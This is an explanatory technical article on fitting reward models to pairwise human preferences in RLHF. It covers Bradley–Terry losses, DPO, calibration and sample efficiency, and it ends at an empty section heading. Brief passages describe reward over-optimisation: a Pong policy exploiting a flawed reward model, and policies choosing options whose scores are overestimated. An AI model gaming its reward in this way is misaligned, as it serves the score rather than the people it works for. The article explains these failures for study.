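# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences: sample efficiency, active querying and calibration

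## What is a reward model, and why learn it from comparisons?

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer. Engineers fit it to people's choices between pairs of options and use it to train another system by reinforcement learning. That system, called the policy, attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. For some tasks the reward is easy to compute. A video game keeps score, and a short program can check the answer to a sum. For many others, nobody knows how to write down the scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The rule would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple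 approximation to it often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

But people can tell good scrambled eggs from bad ones, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. People judge samples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

### The loop, for a robot and for a chatbot

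Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips this way. The policy starts out random. Software cuts the robot's motion into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or says they can't be compared. The software discards pairs that can't be compared and stores the other answers in a database. The reward model, a neural network, is trained on these answers so that the clips people preferred tend to receive a higher total reward than the ones they rejected. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the predicted reward. As the robot's movements change, they provide new clips to compare. After 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, the Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

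New comparisons have to be collected throughout training because the reward model learns only about the kinds of behaviour that the comparisons contain. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a mild case of over-optimisation, in which a policy is trained so hard on a flawed reward model that its score rises while its real quality falls.

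For language models, people compare texts instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. A person asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One answer was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person preferred the second. A reward model fitted to many such choices takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs the score. The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model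 discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors. The language model first learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. The last stage, training the policy, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. This approach saves human labor because people label a limited number of examples, and the fitted reward model can then score as many more as training requires. In the robot and game experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what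 the policy did.

### Why people compare instead of demonstrating or scoring

An engineer could instead ask people to show the machine what to do. In robotics this often fails because the desired behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of a good motion for a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Demonstrating is easier with text, since people can write, but Liu and colleagues note that picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy.

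Imitation also limits the policy to the demonstrators' level, lapses included, whereas a policy trained on comparisons can exceed it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Even after a correction for length, annotators preferred the model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 65% of the time.

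Numerical scores have a different problem, which is that people use the scale differently, so one person's three may be another person's four. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both on a scale from 1 to 5 and in pairs, with five experts judging each painting. They measured how well the experts' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The study collected far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but the gap in agreement remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the counts.

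Comparing may also be quicker than rating. In a small test reported in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five participants needed 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate them, which is a rough indication at best. Collecting a dataset of comparisons may still take more work, because it can require many more judgments. For each quality they judged, the experts of Zhao and colleagues made 612 comparisons to rank 50 paintings that they could have rated with 50 scores.

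The evidence for using comparisons is good but not conclusive. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting their reward model to exact scores from the simulator, which removed human inconsistency as a factor. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games. Comparisons also don't record absolute quality, so a choice between two excellent answers looks the same as a choice between two dreadful ones. Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to put their paintings on a meaningful scale. This loss is mostly harmless when training a chatbot, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best.

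### From handwriting to language models

Psychologists asked people to compare pairs long before roboticists did. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) showed how to turn repeated choices between specimens of handwriting, weights or children's drawings into positions on a scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most reward models still use, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to taste testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and the senses tire quickly, and credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. Roboticists later used the method to learn reward functions, at first mostly simple ones built on hand-designed features. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had a simulated driving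 system choose which questions to ask, and Christiano and colleagues brought in deep neural networks, which don't need hand-designed features. Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 then applied the approach to large language models.

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward for those models. Besides RLHF, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks, used mainly for mathematics and code, and rubrics, where a language model marks an answer against explicit criteria. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but exist only where a program can verify the outcome. Reward models therefore remain in use for open-ended tasks, sometimes by developers who did not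 collect the labels themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, includes a stage of training against a publicly available reward model and collects no new human labels. Anyone who reuses a reward model in this way also inherits its errors.

### What one answer is worth

A comparison is easy to answer, but the answer contains at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). The answer often contains less. If the current model can predict a person's choice with 95% certainty, the answer yields about 0.29 bits on average. If the person sees no difference and picks at random, the answer yields no information about the reward.

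Label noise lowers the figure further. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that every pair has one right answer, and that all annotators find it independently and with the same probability, then each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and a single label carries at most about 0.36 bits about the right answer.

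However, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls preference learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from binary answers. For example, the choice between Zuma and Ramaphosa fits the theory that people like true answers, but it fits equally well the theory that they like long answers or cautious ones.

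Labels also cost money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing in one of their Atari experiments. Those labels were for clips that a person could judge in a few seconds, whereas reading two long answers and checking their facts takes longer.

The number of labels needed therefore matters. Sample efficiency describes how good the reward model, or the policy trained on it, becomes for a given number of labelled comparisons. The choice of pairs also matters. The simplest procedure draws them at random, while in active querying an algorithm picks the pairs it estimates will be most informative for the reward model. Experiments must determine whether active querying improves on random choice enough to justify the added complexity, and the answer may differ between robots and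 chatbots.

The difference between the rewards of two answers, called the margin, can be converted into the probability that a person will prefer the first. The reward model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually choose each answer. For example, among all the pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that answer about 80% of the time. Researchers evaluate these forecasts with measures such as the expected calibration error and the Brier score. Calibration also affects which pairs people are asked to compare, because an algorithm that selects pairs the reward model is uncertain about will waste labels if that uncertainty is poorly calibrated.

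### Two reasons for being unsure

A forecast of 50% can come from ignorance or from a real split in people's preferences. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating it, attributes it to the limited supply of human feedback. If a reward model has seen only the comparison about the South African president, its forecast for a short true answer against a long false one is a guess, because its data don't distinguish a preference for truth from a preference for length. A few labels on pairs like this would show which answer people prefer.

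Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or disagreement in the choices themselves. One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used is by a young man about to go on a date at the beach. One summary mentions that the couple will cycle there and that he is nervous and excited; another leaves out the cycling and calls him terrified. Reasonable readers could prefer either. A thousand more labels on this pair would measure the split more precisely, perhaps as 60 to 40, but wouldn't remove it. Thurstone built his theory on the observation that even the same person, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. An algorithm that queries only the pairs with forecasts nearest 50% will therefore use part of its budget on pairs that will still divide people almost evenly, however many labels it collects.

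The line between the two depends on what information the data include. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each judge's comparisons. The first judge chose the first diet once, and the second judge chose it seven times. Across both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near indifference with some noise. Bradley's analysis attributes the effect of diet mainly to the two judges' disagreement. Recording which judge gave each answer revealed this, and collecting more pooled labels would not have.

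## How is a reward function fitted to pairwise choices?

Fitting starts from a formula that turns two rewards into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives option A the reward $r_A$ and option B the reward $r_B$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function, written σ, of the margin:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

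A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if annotators choose A four times as often as B, the margin is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain the assumptions about people behind this curve. Each answer has a true value, but each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution), the share of annotators who pick A is exactly σ of the margin. If the difference is normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model.

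### The loss and its gradient

The best-fitting rewards are the ones that make people's actual answers most probable. In principle, the computer multiplies together the probabilities that the reward model gave to all the choices people made, and looks for the rewards that make this product largest. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which has the same solution and is easier to compute:

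$$L=-\sum_{\text{labels}}\log\sigma(r_{\text{win}}-r_{\text{lose}})$$

A choice adds 0.11 to this loss if the reward model gave it a probability of 90%, 0.69 if the probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was only 10%. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip, which pulls the margin between the two clips towards zero.

Training lowers the loss in small steps by following its gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. For a single label with margin $d$, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient as

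$$\nabla_\theta L=(\sigma(d)-1)\,\nabla_\theta(r_{\text{win}}-r_{\text{lose}})$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The size of the first factor is the probability that the reward model gave to the option people rejected. If the forecast was 90% for the right option, the factor is 0.1 and the weights barely move. If it was 10%, the factor is 0.9, and each step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's nine times as hard. The correction is therefore largest when the model is confidently wrong.

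The second factor measures how strongly the weights affect this margin. Xie and colleagues show that it tends to grow with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Two programs that differ by one faulty line have almost the same representation, so the correction is small even when the model ranks the faulty one higher. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so they get a large correction. Dividing each pair's loss by this distance improved results by over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

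Large corrections are harmful when the label is wrong. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better option is. The predicted probability then becomes $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(d)$, which stays between 5% and 95%. A label that contradicts a very large margin now contributes almost nothing to the gradient, because random answering explains it.

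### A sum for a clip, a single score for an answer

In robotics, the reward model of Christiano and colleagues scores every moment of a clip, and the clip's reward is the sum:

$$R(\text{clip})=\sum_t r(o_t,a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is its action. The two sums then go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the label applies to the whole clip, it raises the reward of every moment in the winning clip equally. If a clip in which the Hopper flips and then stumbles wins its comparison, the stumble gets as much credit as the flip. The model can learn to reward the two differently only from other comparisons, in which stumbling clips lose.

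Scoring a clip by the plain sum of its rewards assumes that annotators don't care when something good happens in the clip or where the robot ends up. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers an alternative called regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. The study randomly generated 100 small tasks and, for each preference model, fitted reward functions to choices simulated with that same model. Regret led to better performance at every training set size. This suggests that choices based on regret carry more information about the reward, but simulated choices can't show that people choose this way.

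The network's final layer, called the head, gives a language model's answer a single score, $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the network's vector representation of the prompt and answer. The constant $b$ cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. If engineers freeze the rest of the network and train only the head, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' vectors, a technique statisticians applied to paired comparisons in the 1970s.

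### A worked example, and a winner that never loses

Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 8 of 10 trials, and B to C in 7 of 10. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that A beats B. During fitting, each of A's eight wins raises its reward margin over B in proportion to $1-p$, and each of its two losses lowers the margin in proportion to $p$. These effects cancel when $8(1-p)=2p$, so $p$ is 80% and the margin is ln(8/2) = 1.39. In the same way, the margin of B over C is ln(7/3) = 0.85. If we set C's reward to 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 2.23.

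Nobody has compared A with C, but the fitted rewards imply a margin of 2.23, which gives A a 90% chance of winning. This prediction assumes that margins add up. That assumption is useful because it lets a reward model make predictions about pairs that no annotator has seen, but it is also what the model's critics mainly object to.

If A instead wins all ten trials against B, every increase in the margin lowers the loss, so the best-fitting margin is infinite. The ten labels together add 1.05 to the loss when the forecast that A wins is 90%, 0.10 when it is 99% and 0.01 when it is 99.9%. The forecast that A beats C also rises to 100%, even though A and C were never compared.

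Ten wins out of ten is weak evidence for such certainty. If the true preference for A were 80%, A would still win all ten trials about 11% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raise this problem for language models, where it is worse because a typical pair has only one label, so the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all the margins, which is one source of overconfidence.

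One remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large values. In the example, adding half the square of the margin to the loss lowers the best-fitting margin from infinity to 1.63, a forecast of 84%. A penalty one-tenth as strong gives 3.36, or 97%. The ten labels don't determine which penalty is right. Christiano and colleagues penalised the network's weights. They held out some of the comparisons and adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

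Other penalties act on the rewards or the forecasts. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor performance on unfamiliar inputs mainly to too much variation in the lengths of the vectors that enter the head. They limit extreme rewards by penalising any training batch whose rewards don't sum to zero. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum.

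Early stopping has a similar effect because the margin grows more and more slowly. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the margin directly, starting from zero, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss averaged over the ten labels. The forecast reaches 90% after about 100 steps, 99% after about 1,000 and 99.9% after about 10,000. Stopping at step 100 gives a sensible forecast, but it reflects the stopping time as much as the data. Both remedies also shrink the margin when the preference really is overwhelming.

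### What the labels leave open

Adding 5 to every reward does not change the margin between any two answers, so comparisons cannot reveal the constant. With language models, annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without affecting those comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective, which penalizes drifting from a reference model.

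The constants can still mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts. A poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better answer than a reply to a chemistry question that scores 2. The constants can also distort an ensemble's estimate of uncertainty. Two reward models may agree on every margin but differ by a constant, and that difference would look like uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises rewards that are far from zero. Another convention, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is to fix the reward of one reference option.

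Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a line joining every two items that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of the theory, one constraint such as "the rewards sum to zero" fixes the rewards' additive constant only if the graph is connected. If the graph splits into separate groups, as it does for responses to different prompts, each group has its own constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a stricter condition for recovering the rewards, which is that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. An item that never loses breaks this condition, and its fitted margin over the items it beat is infinite.

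Comparing answers to different prompts would connect the otherwise separate sets of comparisons for each prompt. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators and got better reward models, especially when the answers to any one prompt were similar in quality. The simulated annotator was an existing reward model, which scores all answers on one scale, even a poem and a chemistry answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether people could make such comparisons reliably.

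The labels also don't determine the scale of the reward. A more general formula for the choice probability is $\sigma((r_A-r_B)/s)$, where $s$ is the amount of noise in the annotators' judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the case where $s=1$. Doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a fitted reward is always measured in units of annotator noise. For the same two answers, the fitted margin $r_A-r_B$ is 2.20 if careful annotators pick the better one 90% of the time, but 0.85 if hurried annotators pick it 70% of the time.

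The scale of the rewards matters when the policy is trained, because the penalty for drifting from the reference policy has a fixed weight. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving that penalty. Christiano and colleagues fixed the scale by normalizing the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the differences in reward by a single number chosen using held-out labels.

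### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the free constant to skip the separate reward model altogether. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result about the penalised training objective. For any reward function $r$, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

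$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the margin. Engineers can put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

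The trained policy then also serves as a reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer ten times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. The difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, which corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that the preferred answer is chosen. For a prediction of 90%, the ratio between the two factors would have to be about 3.5 billion instead of 20. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a ratio that large, because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of words.

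DPO is more vulnerable than ordinary RLHF when one answer wins every comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the best DPO policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. In ordinary RLHF, regularisation stops the reward model from fitting the labels perfectly, so the difference in reward between the two answers stays finite and the penalty for drifting from the reference policy still works. Their alternative to DPO replaces the log odds, which have no upper limit, with the preference probability itself.

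### Objections to the Bradley–Terry assumption

Some preferences don't fit any set of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that prefers whichever option is better on two of three features, such as a robot's position, speed and stability. Suppose robots A, B and C rank, from best to worst, A, C, B on position, B, A, C on speed and C, B, A on stability. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If the three rankings belong to three annotators instead, majority voting produces the same cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, although each annotator is consistent.

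No reward function can rate B above A, C above B and A above C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the exact requirement, which is that the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof for a symmetrical cycle, in which each option beats the next with the same probability. The three differences in reward are equal and must sum to zero, so each is zero and every probability must be 50%.

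When the requirement fails, training still converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Closeness here is an average over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In the earlier example, A beat B in 8 of 10 trials and B beat C in 7 of 10. If C now beats A in 6 of 10, the best fit gives A a 60% chance against either opponent and rates B and C as equal. It ranks A above C even though C won most of their meetings. This is because, when every pair has the same number of trials, the fit depends only on total wins, and A has 12 while B and C have 9 each.

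If annotators compared A with C far more often, with the same six-to-four split, the fit would rank C highest. The choice of pairs in active querying therefore affects how quickly the fit approaches the truth when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and also which rewards it approaches when the model is wrong.

Standard datasets for language models can hide cyclic preferences. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so it cannot appear in a dataset with two answers per prompt and one label per pair. A ranking of several answers, such as the InstructGPT contractors gave, cannot contain a cycle because it puts the answers in order. Reward models that take both answers as input together can represent cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that early versions needed a lot of computation to rank answers, since the number of pairs grows with the square of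 the number of answers (16 answers make 120 pairs).

The absence of cycles doesn't prove that the fitted reward is right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of annotators who prefer concise answers out of habit. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference perfectly, even where the annotators would choose differently if they paid full attention. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model also fits exactly when winners and losers come independently from two sources. A developer can arrange this by pairing answers from a good generator with answers from a bad one and labelling the good generator's answer as the winner. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how much likelier the good generator is than the bad one to produce a given answer, which may depend on the answer's style as much as its quality.

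A second objection is that language-model data are too sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public contest that ranks chatbots by people's votes. It had 130 competitors and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each competitor played more than 26,000 times on average. In reward modelling, each answer is a competitor and typically plays once. One comparison is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, and it gives no way to score a new one.

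Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model computes every reward from an embedding, a vector that represents the prompt and answer, rather than estimating each score separately. A label about one answer therefore also informs the scores of similar ones. They prove that a deep network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges to the true choice probabilities, and in most cases to the true margins, as labels accumulate, though how many labels this requires is a separate question. The proof assumes that a true reward exists and varies smoothly with the embedding, that training comes close to the best possible fit, and that few comparisons are extremely lopsided. Given these assumptions, it addresses the objection about sparse data but not the one about cycles.

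An error of one percentage point in the forecast shifts the margin by 0.04 when the forecast is near 50%, but by about 1 when the comparison is so lopsided that the forecast is near 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

People's errors may also not follow the logistic curve. In the three-item example this hardly matters, since Thurstone's normal curve predicts that A beats C 91% of the time instead of 90%. The formula fits less well when annotators slip at a constant rate or differ in how careful they are. Sun and colleagues argue that the exact curve is unnecessary. A reward model that ranks answers correctly will pick the best one even if all its probabilities are wrong, and it can learn the ranking as long as annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger.

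"Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" tests a simpler method, which requires only that the reward rank answers correctly. A standard classifier looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log odds of winning serve as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs, the paper used the fitted rewards to choose the best of 500 answers, then scored the choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors suggests an error rate nearer 16%. However, the simulated errors were logistic, as Bradley–Terry assumes, and the simulated preferences had no cycles, so the experiments don't test how well either method works when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

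The order of the rewards is enough for choosing the best of 500 answers, but other uses need more. When a policy is trained with a penalty for drifting, the result depends on the size of each gain relative to the penalty, so stretching some margins and shrinking others changes the result. Calibration and the search for uncertain pairs both depend on the probabilities. Order is also not enough when rewards are summed over clips, because the order of the individual rewards doesn't determine which clip has the higher total. A clip with rewards of 1 and 1 beats a clip with rewards of 0 and 1.8, by 2 to 1.8. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the individual moments, but the second clip now wins by 3.24 to 2.

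## How many comparisons does it take?

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much each one reveals about the reward. When the reward is linear, an exact formula gives this amount. Suppose engineers train only the head of a language model, so that the reward is $r=\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features of an answer and $\theta$ holds the $d$ weights to learn from the labels. Suppose also that they draw the pairs at random or fix them in advance.

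### The Fisher information of one comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Let $z=\phi_A-\phi_B$ be the difference between the two answers' features, so that A wins with probability $p=\sigma(\theta\cdot z)$. Let $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. The log-likelihood of the label is $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the weights simplifies to $(y-p)\,z$. The Fisher information is the expected value of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Since $z$ is fixed, the only random part is $(y-p)^2$, whose average is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This gives

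$$I(\theta)=p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The outer product $zz^\top$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that shows which combination of weights the comparison tests. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how much information the answer gives about that combination. It is 0.25 for a 50/50 pair, 0.0475 for a 95/5 pair and 0.0099 for a 99/1 pair. For the same feature difference, a label on a 50/50 pair therefore gives about five times as much information as one on a 95/5 pair, and about 25 times as much as one on a 99/1 pair. With 100 labels on a single pair, the standard error of the margin is about 0.20 for a 50/50 pair and 0.46 for a 95/5 pair. The 95/5 pair would need about 526 labels to reach 0.20.

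Careless mistakes widen the gap between the two pairs. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the ratio rises from about 5 to about 9.5.

Two nearly identical answers make a 50/50 pair, but their feature difference $z$ is close to zero, so comparing them reveals almost nothing. A useful 50/50 pair sets one feature against another, such as a short true answer against a long false one, and shows how annotators trade truth against length. But it doesn't show the scale of the reward, because doubling all the weights leaves a margin of zero at zero. The information about the scale is $p(1-p)m^2$, where $m$ is the margin, and it peaks at a margin of 2.4, which corresponds to a preference split of about 92/8. A reward model fitted only to near-ties could therefore rank answers well and still have poorly determined probabilities.

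### From one label to many

Information from independent labels adds up. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, write the total as the sum of $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ over all labelled pairs. The error in any one direction that the pairs cover then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, and there are $d$ directions to estimate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into a guarantee. In its simplest form, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

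$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of fitted weights, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, and $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted margins over the pairs in the dataset. Halving this error takes four times as many labels, and a reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many labels to reach the same error.

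The constant γ depends on the range of rewards. $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $B$ the length of the weight vector, so all rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, and γ is $p(1-p)$ at a margin of $LB$. It shrinks exponentially as the range grows. If $LB$ rises from 3 to 6, the guarantee requires more than 300 times as many labels. This is a worst case that allows for a dataset full of lopsided pairs, and a dataset of closer pairs should need far fewer labels. But Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case error is infinite without some limit on the range.

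If the reward can be any smooth function of the embedding, the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem gives a bound on forecast error that shrinks as $n^{-(1+\alpha)\beta/((1+\alpha)\beta+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the dimension of the embedding, $\beta$ measures how smooth the reward is and $\alpha$ measures how rarely choices are lopsided. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and a 100-dimensional embedding, halving the bound takes roughly 67 million times as many labels. Reward models clearly learn faster than this, presumably because the rewards that matter depend on far fewer directions in the embedding.

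Shah and colleagues show that the error shrinks at the same rate with pairwise comparisons as with numerical scores, apart from constant factors, even though a comparison gives at most one bit and a score is a real number. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is.

Labels are harder to count when people rank several answers at once. A contractor who ranks nine answers for InstructGPT produces 36 pairs, but the ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information because many of the pairs follow from the others. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the 36 pairs as if they were separate labels still converges to the right weights, but with enough data, fitting the ranking as a whole gives a more precise estimate.

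### Which pairs the data contain

A reward model can have a small error on the compared pairs and a large error on others. If the true answer is also the longer one in every labelled pair, as in the example about the South African president, even a million labels determine only the sum of the weights on truth and length.

Optimising the policy can make this worse. An option that appears in few comparisons may get a high reward estimate by luck, and a policy trained to maximise reward will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels. If the policy instead maximises a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts more reward from options with less data, the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model works partly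 for this reason.

For items with separate scores, Shah and colleagues show how coverage depends on which pairs are compared. With $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the best achievable total squared error is of order $d^2/n$. Comparing all pairs achieves this, and so does comparing every item with one central item. But if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error is at least of order $d^3/n$, because the errors of all the links accumulate in the score difference between the two ends. For 50 items, this is at least about 50 times the best achievable error, ignoring constants.

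The central item has to be a reasonable match for the others. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example where the policy's answers are always compared with those of a weak reference model. The policy's answer nearly always wins, so the labels reveal little about which of its good answers is best, and the number of rounds needed to find the best one can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Pukdee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, learning from finite data depends on the margins and on how well the comparisons connect the options.

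### Learning curves in practice

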